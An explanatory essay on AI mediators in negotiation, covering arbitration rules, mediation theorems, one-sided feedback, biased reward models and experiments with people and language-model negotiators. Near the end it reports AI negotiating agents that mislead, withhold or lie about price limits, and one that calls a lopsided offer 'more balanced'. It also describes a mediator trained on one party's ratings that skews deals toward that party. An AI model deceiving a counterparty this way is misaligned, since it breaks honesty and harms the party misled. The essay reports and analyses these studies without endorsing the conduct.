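In some disputes, including salary disputes in American baseball, an arbitrator must choose one of the two sides' final offers. This rule makes an extreme claim more likely to lose, whereas splitting the difference rewards it.

Suppose the arbitrator picks the offer closer to the price he considers fair. The parties don't know that price, but they expect it to follow a bell curve centred on 50 with a standard deviation of 10. In equilibrium, the buyer offers about 37.5 and the seller asks about 62.5, so the average outcome is 50. If the buyer offered 20 instead, she would win only about 19% of the time and pay 54 on average. If she offered 50, she would win more often but still pay more on average, about 53. The rule therefore moderates claims without making them honest, and the offers are further apart when the parties are less certain about the arbitrator's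 view.

This only works if the loser has to accept the result. If the buyer could refuse 62.5 and return to bargaining, she would risk little by starting with an extreme offer. The arbitrator may also impose a price beyond a party's threshold, so the procedure gives up voluntary participation. An AI mediator whose proposals take effect only by agreement can't use this procedure unless the parties waive their right to refuse. The mediator would also need an estimate of the fair price that doesn't depend on the parties' own claims, or they could win by shifting that estimate.

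### Mediators that can only recommend

A mediator that cannot impose a deal must also consider whether the parties will follow its advice. *Optimal Mediation Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2024) studies a sale in which only the seller knows the quality of the item and only the buyer knows how keen she is to buy it. Better items cost the seller more to provide and are worth more to every buyer. The mediator knows neither the quality nor the buyer's keenness at the start. It commits to a procedure that can involve many rounds of private messages and fees, and that ends with the mediator quoting each side a price and recommending whether to trade. Either party can leave at any point.

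Fan and colleagues proved that no such procedure can be incentive compatible, obeyed and informative at once. If the parties report honestly and follow the recommendations, the mediator must recommend trade either always or never, so its recommendations convey no information.

On the seller's side of the proof, the seller knows his own cost, so he wants to trade if the quoted price is above it and not if the price is below it, regardless of what the mediator recommends. For him to obey, the mediator must always recommend trade in the first case and never in the second. All sellers who trade must get the same price, since otherwise they would claim whichever quality paid the most. The recommendation can therefore reveal only whether the quality is below some cut-off.

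The buyer must also face a single price, low enough that the least keen buyer accepts when quality is low and high enough that the keenest buyer refuses when quality is high. Suppose quality and keenness are each uniformly distributed between 1 and 2, the buyer values an item at quality times keenness, and quality below 1.5 counts as low. The least keen buyer then values a low-quality item at 1.25 on average, and the keenest buyer values a high-quality item at 3.5 on average. The price would have to be at most 1.25 and at least 3.5, which is impossible.

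The calculation assumes that a party who ignores advice not to trade still gets the full benefit of trading. This is a strong assumption, because the other party has received the same advice and would have to ignore it too. The result fits best where the two can easily complete the deal without the mediator. A buyer and seller who have found each other through an AI mediator can often do that, but not if the mediator's silence ends the negotiation.

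Fan and colleagues cover that case by giving the mediator a veto, which lets it be informative and still get honest reports. But a mediator that maximises its own revenue favours low-quality items. In one of their examples, the cost is 1.5 times the quality, and a buyer of keenness 2 would gain from an item of any quality. The mediator still arranges no trades above a quality of 1.5, the middle of the range. Sellers of higher-quality items therefore have little reason to take part, which is a version of the "lemons" problem in used-car markets.

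The other exception is when the seller's cost doesn't depend on quality. The mediator can then pay him exactly his cost, which leaves him indifferent and willing to follow any advice. In an example with a cost of 2, a buyer of keenness 1.75 is told to trade only if the quality is at least 1.33, and pays 2.67. The keenest buyer is always told to trade and pays 2.50. Less keen buyers pay more because they learn more about the quality from the recommendation.

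An AI mediator may meet neither condition, because it usually cannot veto what the parties do later and better goods usually cost more. The used-machine sale avoids the problem for a different reason, which is that both parties know what they are trading and each knows its own threshold. The trilemma matters when the seller knows about a hidden defect and the buyer relies on the mediator to discover it.

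### Rewarding honesty with information

In *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, Dai and Merotto (2026) ask what a mediator can do using only messages, without paying the parties or controlling what they do. In their model, several players each choose an action, as competing firms choose prices. When one firm raises its price, the others want to raise theirs. Each player has private information that is independent of the others'. The mediator commits to a rule for turning reports into private recommendations. Each player then reports privately to the mediator, receives a recommendation, and is free to ignore it.

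A false report can change what rivals do, which gives each firm a reason to lie. A firm's report can also change how much it learns about its rivals, and the mediator can use this to reward honesty. Revealing everything wouldn't work, because a liar would then learn as much as an honest firm.

In Dai and Merotto's solution, the mediator sends a deliberately noisy message. Firms report whether demand for their product is high or low. If every report is low, the mediator chooses at random between a blue and a red message. If any report is high, it always sends red. A firm that reports low demand sometimes sees blue and learns that its rivals' demand is low too. A firm that reports high demand always sees red and learns nothing, but it benefits because its rivals charge more on average. Firms with low demand give up some of that benefit in exchange for better information. If the firms instead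 announced their demand directly to one another, a firm's own announcement could not change what it learned from the others, so better information could not be an incentive to report low demand.

This works only under certain conditions, and it fails completely when firms have private information about their costs instead of demand. High-cost firms want to charge more themselves, but low-cost firms gain more from a rival's price increase because they earn more on each extra sale. If reporting high costs led rivals to raise their prices, low-cost firms would have the strongest incentive to report high costs. Dai and Merotto proved that no mediator can communicate anything useful in this case, however the costs are distributed.

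When firms have private information about demand, communication is possible only if the lowest possible demand is far enough below the average. For example, suppose two firms have a common cost of 10, a base demand of 5, and a private addition to demand with a minimum of 0. If each firm's price has a moderate effect on the other's sales (a coefficient of 1/4 in the model), the addition must average more than 10. When communication works, every firm does at least as well as it would without it, but the total gain is smaller than if the mediator could see the firms' private information.

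The model doesn't describe bargaining over a single deal, where the parties make one joint decision. Information can reward a party only if it helps with a choice that party still has to make, such as whether to keep looking for another supplier. A mediator might tell a buyer a little about how flexible the seller is if she admits to some flexibility herself, and nothing if she claims to have none. The buyer could also use what she learned to bargain harder, which the model leaves out. The noise also has to follow fixed odds that the parties know. When a language model decides case by case how much to disclose, there are no such odds, so a party can't work out what it would gain from an honest answer.

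## When feedback comes mostly from one side

The proofs about honest reporting mostly treat the two parties alike, assuming the mediator doesn't yet know either one's threshold. In practice, the mediator may know far more about one party than the other. If the seller has answered forty questions and rated a dozen drafts while the buyer has typed two sentences, nearly all the training data describes the seller. When feedback is this one-sided, either party can end up with most of the surplus, depending on what the mediator optimises.

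### The price most likely to win both acceptances

Take the sale of the machine again, with the seller's threshold at 20 and the buyer's at 80. Suppose the mediator has estimated both correctly but is confident only about the seller, so *s* is 1 on his acceptance curve and 10 on hers. The slope of each curve is 1/*s*, so his is 1 and hers is 0.1. If the slopes were equal, the mediator would propose the midpoint of 50.

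Let *S* and *B* be the predicted chances that the seller and the buyer accept. The mediator looks for the price that maximises *S* × *B*. For each small unit of price, *S* rises by a proportion 1 × (1 − *S*) and *B* falls by a proportion 0.1 × (1 − *B*). At the best price these cancel out:

1 − *S* = 0.1 × (1 − *B*)

The buyer must therefore be ten times as likely to refuse as the seller. When an offer is well inside a party's threshold, that party's chance of refusing it is close to e^(−slope × surplus). If *x* is the seller's surplus, the condition becomes e^(−*x*) = 0.1 × e^(−0.1(60 − *x*)). Taking logarithms gives 1.1*x* = 6 + ln 10, so *x* is about 7.5.

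The mediator thus proposes a price of about 27.5, which leaves the seller 7.5 of the 60 and the buyer 52.5. The slopes are invented for illustration, but in general a mediator with this objective pushes the party it can predict well towards that party's threshold, because it can get close with little risk of a refusal.

The seller gets 22.5 less at a price of 27.5 than at 50, while the predicted chance that both accept rises only from 95.3% to 99.4%. Every price between about 23 and 50 has at least a 95% chance, so a small difference in predicted acceptance determines how the parties divide almost half of the surplus.

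A buyer who understands this has a reason to say nothing. If the mediator had as much information about her as it has about the seller, she would get 30. Staying silent leaves its estimate of her uncertain and gets her 52.5, without a lie that anyone could later expose. If she answered its questions and falsely claimed a limit of 60, she would get 40.

Silence might also change the mediator's central estimate. Suppose it assumes that a buyer who says nothing has a threshold of 60, the average for buyers, again with an *s* of 10. It then proposes about 26. Any buyer with a threshold above about 32 prefers this to the midpoint she would get if the mediator had an accurate estimate of her threshold. Nearly all buyers would therefore stay silent, and the mediator would learn almost nothing from their silence.

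The seller's best response is to exaggerate, and one-sided feedback makes this unusually effective. Each unit he adds to his claimed threshold raises the price by about ten elevenths of a unit, compared with half a unit when the slopes are equal. If he claims 50, and his answers are consistent enough to keep *s* at 1, the price rises from 27.5 to about 55. The buyer has given the mediator nothing to check his claim against. But if he claimed 80, the price would be about 83, and the buyer would refuse it.

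### A mediator graded by the seller

Suppose only the seller rates the results, and the operator trains the mediator to earn higher ratings from him. He rates each deal by his surplus and gives a failed negotiation zero. The mediator then maximises (*p* − 20) × *B*, and the buyer's interests count only because she can refuse a deal.

With an *s* of 10 for the buyer, the best price under this objective is about 67, which gives the seller a gain of 47 and the buyer a gain of 13. As the mediator learns more about the buyer, it can propose a price closer to her limit of 80 with less risk that she walks away. The table compares the two objectives, with prices rounded to the nearest half unit.

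| *s* for the buyer | Price most likely to win both acceptances | Price with the best expected rating from the seller |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27.5 | 67 |
| 5 | 31.5 | 69 |
| 2 | 40.5 | 73.5 |
| 1 | 50 | 76 |

The buyer does much worse when the seller grades the mediator, but under both objectives she pays more as the mediator learns more about her. Extreme vagueness can still backfire. When *s* is 20, the mediator graded by the seller proposes 71, because the buyer might be willing to pay far more than 80, which makes a high price worth trying.

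The price the mediator learns to propose also depends on how the seller gives feedback. If he only said yes or no and accepted every price above his threshold, a price of 26 would satisfy him almost completely, and his feedback would not push the price higher. If he rated proposals whether or not the buyer accepted them, nothing would keep the price below 80, and the mediator would learn to propose deals that fail.

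If the mediator's only objective is to maximize the seller's graded ratings, he has less reason to lie than one might expect, because the mediator already favors him. He can still gain by lying if he knows more about the buyer than the mediator does. Suppose he has heard that her limit is 80, while the mediator's *s* for her is still 10. By rating deals as though his own threshold were 58, he can raise the price from 67 to 79. The operator's records would show that the mediator's ratings need improving, with no feedback from the buyer to suggest otherwise.

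The buyer gains little from answering honestly here, because the mediator uses her answers only to predict how bad a deal she will accept. She does better to withhold them or, if she will use the mediator again, to pretend that acceptable offers are unacceptable.

### When only one threshold is private

Economic theory gives a benchmark for the extreme case in which everyone knows the seller's threshold but only the buyer knows her own. Efficient trade is then possible with honest reports and no subsidy, unlike when both thresholds are private. The mediator sets the price at the seller's threshold of 20, and the buyer accepts whenever the machine is worth more than that to her. She has no reason to lie, every worthwhile deal goes through, and she keeps the entire surplus.

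The seller can't get a better result without losing deals. Suppose the seller will accept 20 and buyers' thresholds are spread evenly between 20 and 100. An efficient rule must give a buyer at 21 a deal for no more than 21, and a buyer at 80 can get the same price by imitating that buyer. At a price of 20, every deal goes through and the buyer gets the whole surplus, which averages 40. At a price of 40, a quarter of the deals fail, and the expected gain is 15 for the seller and 22.5 for the buyer. At 60, half fail, and the expected gain is 20 for the seller and 10 for the buyer.

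The buyer keeps only the surplus that depends on her private information. If market data showed that no buyer's threshold was below 50, the mediator could charge 50 without losing a deal and give the seller 30.

In the fixed-cost version of the model by Fan and colleagues, the seller gets only his cost, and the buyer keeps some surplus, which grows with how much she values the item. The mediator takes a share that an impartial mediator would leave to the parties. Fan and colleagues also cite work by Jehiel and Pauzner on cases where the seller privately knows something that determines what the item is worth to the buyer. Full efficiency can be impossible in those cases. The benchmark therefore applies when one side's private information is the limit of what it will accept, but it may not apply when the seller knows about a hidden defect.

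### Where the imbalance comes from

Some parties use the mediator more often than others. The firm that buys a machine every month leaves twelve sets of answers a year, while each seller leaves one. If the mediator's goal is agreement, this could hurt the firm, because the mediator learns its limits. But the firm also learns how the mediator responds to different claims. And if the operator grades the mediator by average user satisfaction, the firm's ratings carry twelve times the weight of any one seller's.

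Refusals without reasons create a less obvious imbalance. Suppose a buyer turns down a price of 60 with delivery in June and doesn't explain why. She may be unable to pay more than 55, or she may be able to pay 80 but waiting until June would cost her 25. She would accept a price of 50 in both cases, but delivery in May at the original price only in the second, so a mediator that seeks agreement cuts the price.

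If the date was the real problem and the seller could deliver in May at a cost of 3, the price cut is a poor deal for both. It leaves the buyer with a surplus of 5 and the seller with 30, while delivery in May at the old price would have given them 20 and 37. Hiding her limit can benefit the buyer, but she usually wants the mediator to know what matters most to her, unless she plans to misstate it.

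Many operators may keep full records only of concluded deals, since those produce a contract and an invoice. Suppose again that buyers' thresholds are spread evenly between 20 and 100, that all sellers are at 20, and that everyone states their threshold honestly in an interview. If the mediator has been proposing 60, only buyers with thresholds above 60 appear in the log, and their average threshold is 80, compared with 60 for all buyers. A mediator that proposes the midpoint between the two sides' average thresholds would choose 40 from complete records but 50 from the log.

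Retraining on later deals doesn't remove the error. At a price of 50, the buyers who accept average 75, so the next price is 47.5, and with further retraining the price settles at about 46.7. A third of buyers refuse that price, compared with a quarter at 40. The operator can't see these refusals because the log records only parties who accepted.

The problem is worse if the log contains no interviews, only the prices that parties accepted. It then has no examples of prices that were too high for a buyer or too low for a seller, so an acceptance model can't locate either threshold. One advantage is that a feigned rejection can't lower the price in later disputes, because the log omits all rejections, including honest ones.

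### Firms that know the arbitrators

The best measurements of what a repeat player gains come from arbitration. *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2025) studied about 5,000 disputes between American consumers and financial advisers from 1998 to 2019. The regulator that runs these arbitrations sends both sides a random list of possible arbitrators. Each side strikes some names and ranks the rest, and the arbitrator with the best combined ranking hears the case.

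The choice of arbitrator has a large effect on awards. Details of the case and the adviser explained 19% of the variation in awards, and adding the arbitrator's identity raised this to 55%, although part of that increase is noise because many arbitrators decided few cases. After correcting for noise, an arbitrator who was one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awarded 14 percentage points less of the amount claimed, or $33,600 less on the median claim of $240,000.

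In 536 cases where the list of candidates was known, Egan and colleagues found that arbitrators with below-average awards were about 50% more likely to be selected than those with above-average awards. If both sides knew the candidates equally well, each would strike those who favoured the other, and leaning towards the industry wouldn't improve an arbitrator's chances. In a plain-language account of the research, Seru (2023) attributes the firms' advantage partly to how carefully they track the results of past cases.

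Other evidence also points to knowledge as the cause. Consumers who hired lawyers specialising in these arbitrations got arbitrators whose awards were about 8 percentage points higher than those of arbitrators in cases where consumers represented themselves. Consumers who hire such lawyers may differ in other ways, so the lawyers may not account for the whole gap. In 2007 the regulator replaced unlimited strikes with a limit of four per side on each list, and the effect of the firms' advantage fell by more than half.

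Arbitrators earn fees only when the parties select them, so they all have a reason to favour the side that knows their records. Egan and colleagues fitted a model of this competition to the data and estimate that choosing arbitrators without any input from the parties would raise the average award by $60,000. About 60% of that increase would come from removing the firms' advantage in using strikes. The other 40% would come from removing arbitrators' incentive to shift their decisions to get selected, which hurts even a consumer who knows the candidates well.

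This second effect resembles what happens when only the seller grades the mediator. If firms select, pay for and can replace an AI mediator, its operator has a similar reason to please them, even if each consumer has an equal say within a dispute. In Egan and colleagues' model, doubling arbitrators' pay would reduce awards by $45,000 on average, because arbitrators would gain more from being selected. Consumers in the model would also do worse if both sides could strike more candidates from the list of arbitrators.

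The comparison is limited because arbitrators' decisions bind the parties, so a consumer can't refuse a bad result as a party in mediation can. The firms' advantage also comes from knowing the arbitrator, whereas one-sided feedback concerns what the mediator knows about the parties. The $60,000 figure depends on the model's assumptions, while the selection pattern comes directly from the random lists.

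### Models trained mostly on one group

Similar problems appear in the reward models used to train chatbots. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, tested such models on the DSP dataset, which they adapted so that users fell into five preference types. Two types made up 60% and 25% of users, and the three minority types made up 5% each.

A single model trained on everyone's choices predicted preferences correctly 72% of the time overall, which concealed its failure for minority users. It was right 79% of the time for the majority but only 31% of the time for the minorities, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. It had probably learned what the majority liked and applied it to people who often wanted the opposite.

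Personalisation doesn't reliably fix this. Two methods that Zhao and colleagues tested, both designed to learn individual differences, scored only 31% and 34% for minority users. A third, which gives the model a learned representation of each user, scored 70%. In a second dataset, where the minority was the 15% of users with the least common preferences, the pooled model scored 57% for them and 88% for the majority.

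A small imbalance in feedback can affect a system's choices as much as a large one. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers two groups that prefer different options, with one group making up slightly more than half the total. Standard training on comparisons gives the larger group's favourite a slightly higher score, then teaches the system to pick the highest-scoring option, so it picks that favourite every time. A mediator that learned a standard delivery clause this way would switch completely from the sellers' version to the buyers' once more than half the comparisons favoured the buyers' version. If the split were close, a party could gain a lot by submitting a few false comparisons.

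Kim and colleagues propose choosing options with probabilities that roughly match each group's share of the population, which their method estimates from the comparisons alone. They also cap the probability that a group can gain for its favourite option by misreporting, and the cap rises with the group's true share. This limits large-scale manipulation but doesn't make honesty the best strategy for any individual. Population shares are also the wrong target in a dispute between two parties, because a buyer and a seller deserve an equal say even if the seller belongs to a group that supplies 90% of the records.

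### Majority and minority views in the Habermas Machine

A mediator can also give a minority more weight than its share of the group. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) measured this in the original experiments on the Habermas Machine, reported in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They converted each opinion and group statement into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, and used these lists to place each text on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with the question under discussion. They then estimated how much weight the majority's and the minority's opinions had in each group statement.

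Minorities made up 29% of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements. After participants wrote critiques, the minority's weight in the revised statements rose to 0.36 (standard error 0.03). Each minority member then counted for about 38% more than each majority member.

Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement prompts objections from the minority because it appeals to the majority, and that the revision responds to those objections. Participants generally preferred the revised statements, so responding to the objections may have made the result more acceptable to everyone. Even so, the majority grew more often than the minority did, in 29% to 32% of the rounds that began with disagreement compared with 20% to 26%.

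The measure is imperfect, because a text's position on the line correlated only moderately (0.64) with its writer's own rating of the question. The pattern still matters for honest reporting, because if a mediator gives extra weight to people who object, someone who is fairly happy with a draft may gain by writing a harsh critique. The experiments didn't test this.

### Reweighting scarce data

The simplest remedy is to count each record from the under-represented side more heavily. The table shows the percentage of preferences predicted correctly with this and other methods in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

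| Training method | DSP: minority | DSP: majority | Second dataset: minority | Second dataset: majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 31 | 79 | 57 | 88 |
| Learned representation of each user | 70 | 78 | 70 | 89 |
| Extra weight for minority users | 73 | 76 | 73 | 90 |
| Further training on minority data only | 83 | 49 | 87 | 74 |
| PAFO | 74 | 79 | 75 | 91 |

Reweighting raised minority accuracy by 3 points in both datasets, compared with the model that represents each user. Majority accuracy fell by 2 points in DSP and did not fall in the second dataset. These modest effects concern preferences between chatbot answers, and nobody has shown that the same figures hold for bargaining.

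Reweighting also adds no information. If sellers supply 900 records and buyers 100, each buyer's record has to count nine times to balance them. Software that treated the nine copies as separate observations would overstate the precision of its estimates, shrinking the buyer's *s* by a factor of about three. In the example with slopes of 1 and 0.1, this would raise the price from 27.5 to about 35, even though the mediator had learned nothing new about her. A buyer's false statement would also count nine times, so reweighting increases the reward for lying on the side with less data.

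Another approach compares each person's scores only with those of similar people. Suppose sellers rate drafts between 7 and 9, and buyers rate them between 2 and 4. Compared with the pooled average, even a buyer's favourite draft looks bad. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) describes a training method that instead judges each output against the reward structure of the group it is meant for. A group then gains nothing by raising all its ratings equally, though its members can still misstate which drafts they prefer.

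### Separate models and stated uncertainty

Training a separate model for each group avoids diluting the minority's data, but using the wrong group's model can give poor results. In the table, the model that received further training on minority data did no better than chance for DSP's majority. PAFO trains a specialist for each group and then trains a single model to reproduce the right specialist's judgment on each comparison. This requires group labels only during training, which matters because a chatbot usually has no group label for its user.

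A mediator knows who is buying and who is selling, so it can easily keep a separate acceptance model for each role. It may not know whether a buyer is a struggling workshop or a large dealer. If it also keeps separate models for these two kinds of buyer, the dealer gains by posing as the workshop.

The mediator should also record how uncertain each model is. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler and colleagues suggest that a system could consider the range of preferences a person might have, and its confidence in each, instead of relying on a single best guess. This helps when the system would otherwise treat a poor guess as fact. But the mediator that proposed 27.5 already took its uncertainty into account, and the problem arose because predicted acceptance was its only goal.

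Suppose the mediator instead picks the price that maximizes the predicted chance of joint acceptance times the product of the estimated surpluses, which is the product used in the Nash solution. With the same slopes, it proposes about 48. The predicted chance of a deal falls from 99.4% to 96%, but the seller's surplus rises from 7.5 to 28. The buyer's vagueness now gains her only 2, as long as the mediator's central estimate of her threshold stays at 80.

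If the mediator assumes an average threshold of 60 when a buyer is silent, the new objective gives a price of about 38, so a buyer at 80 still gains by saying nothing. But buyers below about 56 would do better to reveal their thresholds. If they can prove them, for instance with a dealer's quotation, the mediator can treat silence as a sign of a higher threshold and raise its estimate, which gives the next group of buyers a reason to come forward. Without proof, the same buyers could claim a low threshold.

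### A minimum from each side

An operator could also refuse to make proposals until both parties have answered a certain number of questions. This prevents silence but not lying. A buyer whose answers bring her *s* down to 1 and who falsely claims a limit of 60 still leaves the seller 20, whereas the silent buyer left him 7.5. A buyer could get around the rule by giving vague or contradictory answers, so the operator should measure how much the answers narrow the mediator's estimate, not just count them.

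Whether a quota is fair depends on why the mediator collects feedback. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, a 2026 paper, distinguishes three roles for the people whose judgments train language models. They can extend the designers' judgment, supply evidence, or exercise authority of their own. If feedback is only evidence, a quota makes sense when it improves predictions, but if people have authority, there may be a case for guaranteeing a small group some influence beyond its numbers. The parties to a deal have authority over it because it can't take effect without their consent, so each has a claim to be heard even if the mediator could predict its answers.

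More feedback doesn't guarantee a better model. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compares language models' judgments in content moderation with those of different demographic groups. The models' judgments were systematically far from those of one group, even though it was the largest in the pool, with 169 people. Models from different organisations gave nearly identical results, which suggests, according to the paper, that the bias arose before any task-specific training. A mediator built on such a model could collect its quota of feedback from every party and still misread some of them.

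An operator can check for this by comparing the mediator's predictions with actual decisions, separately for each kind of party. This requires keeping records of refusals as well as deals. If the estimate for one side remains poor, the mediator could instead use a posted price, which neither party can change by staying silent.

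## What people and AI agents do in experiments

The models in the earlier sections mostly assume that parties can work out when a lie would benefit them and will then tell it. Experiments can show whether real people do this. The best evidence comes from studies in which people believed that an AI would learn from their decisions, although the AI in those studies was not a mediator.

### Refusing money to train an AI

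Many of these studies use the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. The responder is therefore in much the same position as a party who will get nothing if they reject a mediator's proposal. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people often refuse offers below about 30% of the total.

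*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) analysed the decisions of 213 people recruited online. Each responded to 24 offers to split $10, which gave the responder between $1 and $6. Half of the offers came from an AI and half from another person. The researchers told 110 participants that their answers would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and a webcam icon reminded them of this in every round. The other 103 heard nothing about training.

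The people who thought they were training an AI refused more of the unfair offers, those of $1 to $3, than the other group did (p = 0.01). The two groups accepted fair offers at similar rates. The effect of training was larger for unfair offers than for fair ones (p = 0.003). Whether an offer came from the AI or from a person made no reliable difference.

The refusals cost participants very little. Each participant received 5% of what they had earned in one randomly chosen round. If all six amounts came up equally often, someone who refused every unfair offer gave up an average of 5 cents out of a possible 17.5. The later session paid 15%, so a participant who played it only against the newly trained AI could recover the 5 cents if the AI's average offer rose by 33 cents. Refusing unfair offers could therefore have been a profitable plan, like the firm's refusals in the monthly purchases.

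A second experiment tested whether participants were motivated by their own later earnings. In it, 127 people expected to meet the AI they trained, 107 were told that only other people would meet it, and 101 were told nothing about training. Both training groups refused more unfair offers than the control group (p < 0.001 for each) and did not differ reliably from each other (p = 0.69). They also accepted slightly fewer fair offers, apparently because they refused more offers of $4.

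Training did not make people noticeably more likely to refuse an even split or better in either experiment. The firm in the earlier example refused a price that would have given it two thirds of the surplus because it wanted almost all of the surplus. Treiman and colleagues found people refusing poor offers, which is a milder problem for a mediator than refusing good ones.

People who change their behaviour to train an AI can keep doing so after the training ends. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies in which people changed their decisions to teach an AI to make fair proposals, whether or not they could benefit themselves. Each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from the researchers' university, WashU. The researchers later invited participants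 back and told them that their answers would not train anything. Those who had trained an AI before still behaved as if they were training one, which the researchers interpret as a habit.

If a woman refuses $3 to train the mediator, an acceptance model will overestimate what she would need in an ordinary negotiation. But if she later keeps refusing $3 out of habit, the estimate will become correct. An operator who compared the model's predictions with her later decisions would find nothing wrong, even though collecting the data had changed the threshold the model was meant to estimate.

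### Strategy or a sense of fairness

When an AI will make the offers, selfish and fair-minded people both have a reason to refuse low ones. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) separated the two motives by having the AI respond to offers instead of making them. In three experiments, some participants learned that their answers would train this AI, and that they or other participants would make the offers in a later session.

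People who will later make offers to the AI they are training can earn more by teaching it to accept low ones. If the AI learns to accept $2 out of $10, the person who trained it can later propose a split that leaves her $8. If it learns to refuse anything below $4, she can keep only $6. Accepting a low offer during training also earns her money immediately. Participants still refused unfair offers, and the researchers conclude that participants relied more on intuition than on deliberate calculation.

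Participants refused unfair offers from an AI whether it would later make offers to them again, meet only strangers, or respond to their own offers. A norm of fairness explains this much better than strategy does. A selfish strategist would refuse low offers only in the first situation. She would not give up money to train an AI that only strangers would meet, and she would accept low offers from an AI that would later respond to hers.

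People may also have trained an AI for strangers because they hoped strangers were doing the same for them. The researchers did not ask participants about their motives. Wouter Kool, one of the three researchers, told WashU that people may not have been thinking about future consequences at all and may just have followed their usual inclination to reject unfair offers. Participants in the 2023 experiments also had to guess how the AI would learn, so even those who wanted to act strategically would have had little information to plan with.

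The stakes in these experiments were also low, and Treiman and colleagues cite research showing that people are more willing to accept unfair offers when more money is involved. A person who gives up a few cents on principle might not give up a month's rent, and a company with a purchasing department might do the calculation that these participants skipped. The experiments are therefore better evidence about a mediator for flatmates than about one for commercial contracts.

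A mediator that proposes even splits can still provoke refusals based on fairness, because each party judges fairness from what she knows. Suppose the buyer whose threshold is 80 believes, wrongly, that the seller's machine is worthless as scrap. At a price of 50, she would see herself getting 30 of a total surplus of 80, less than 40%, and might refuse on principle. But the scrap merchant would pay 20, so the surplus is actually 60 and she would be refusing an even split. The mediator would lower its estimate of her threshold, just as it would after a feigned rejection.

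### Listeners who shape their recommendations

Recommendation systems learn from the same people repeatedly, as a mediator does with repeat users. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player to test whether listeners change their behaviour to influence what a system will recommend. They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657. Each person listened to music in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs.

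The player actually picked the songs at random, and the experiment varied what listeners were told. Half expected personal recommendations at the end, while the other half thought the study was about the tastes of the general population. Before the second session, a third of each half were told that the system would give more weight to likes and dislikes. Another third were told that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song, and the rest were told nothing new.

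Listeners who thought that likes and dislikes mattered most used them on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who thought that listening time mattered most. The uninformed group fell in between. There was weaker evidence that people who had heard about listening time varied it more from song to song, as they would if they stayed longer with songs they wanted more of and left others sooner. That difference wasn't statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

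Listeners who expected personal recommendations also behaved differently from those who didn't. They liked or disliked 3.6 more songs, skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, and clicked other controls 6.9 more times. They listened to each song for less time, as though they were giving up some enjoyment to provide more feedback. Cen and colleagues doubt that people were only trying to please the experimenters, partly because the instructions never mentioned the other controls.

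When promised recommendations, people who used music services more than once a week liked or disliked 4.7 more songs, compared with 1.5 more among less frequent users. This fits the idea that people put more effort into shaping a system's behaviour when they care more about its later output. The researchers had expected people under 35 to be more strategic than older people, but found no consistent difference.

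In a survey afterwards, 53% of participants said they had probably or definitely changed how they interacted between the two sessions. Nearly half said they try to influence the recommendation systems they use in daily life. Some use a private browsing mode or keep separate accounts for different moods. Others ignore content they like because they don't want too much of it later, which amounts to feigning rejection.

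Most of the changes in the experiment itself were not lies, however. A listener who presses "like" more often may just be expressing her real tastes more clearly. She and the music service also want much the same thing, and no other listener loses when her recommendations improve, whereas in a price negotiation the seller loses whatever the buyer gains by misleading the mediator. The study therefore shows that people adjust their signals to what they believe about an algorithm, but not how far they would mislead one when doing so harms someone else. An operator who tells parties which of their signals count most should still expect those signals to change.

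### Language models that bargain with private limits

Parties may have AI agents negotiate for them, and these agents can carry out calculations that people would find tedious. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) had language models bargain over cheap groceries such as rice and soap. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and the seller simultaneously submitted a price and a written message. Trades followed the midpoint rule from Chatterjee and Samuelson's sealed offers. The buyer's threshold was always above the seller's, so both could always gain from a deal.

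The researchers tested five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba without any special training, in 320 negotiations each. Sometimes both agents knew both thresholds, sometimes only one did, and sometimes each knew only its own and the range of the other's. GPT-5.2 then read the transcripts, along with the true thresholds, and scored each informed agent's honesty. A score of 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading but technically true statements, 2 meant withholding information without lying, and 4 meant being fully helpful even against the agent's own interest.

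When one agent knew both thresholds, its honesty score averaged between 1.01 and 1.26, depending on the model and the role. These agents misled or withheld information more often than they lied outright. Among those that did lie, one seller run by Claude Opus 4.7 claimed a minimum price about a dollar above its true one.

The dishonesty didn't help. Theory predicts that an agent who knows both thresholds should capture most of the surplus, but the uninformed agent did better with all five models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, uninformed buyers got 70% of the surplus and informed sellers 29%, and results were similar with the roles reversed. The uninformed agents made ambitious demands, and the informed agents conceded towards them. Nearly all the negotiations ended in a deal.

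Lies that fail against another bargainer might still work on a mediator. The uninformed agents made their own demands, which kept the price from changing whatever the other side claimed. A mediator that proposes the midpoint between two stated thresholds makes no demands, so if it had used the minimum that the seller overstated by a dollar, it would have proposed a price 50 cents higher.

In direct talks, the other side can also object to a misleading claim. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes a negotiation between two copies of GPT-5.1 in which one called its counteroffer "more balanced" while raising its own share of the gains from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other objected, and they reached a more even agreement. In another case, Gemini disputed GPT-5.1's claim that no trade could benefit both, and the two then found the best trade available. If either claim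 had gone privately to a mediator, the other agent could not have challenged it.

### Training an agent on profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a higher reward. The reward was the agent's share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. It included no term for honesty or deception.

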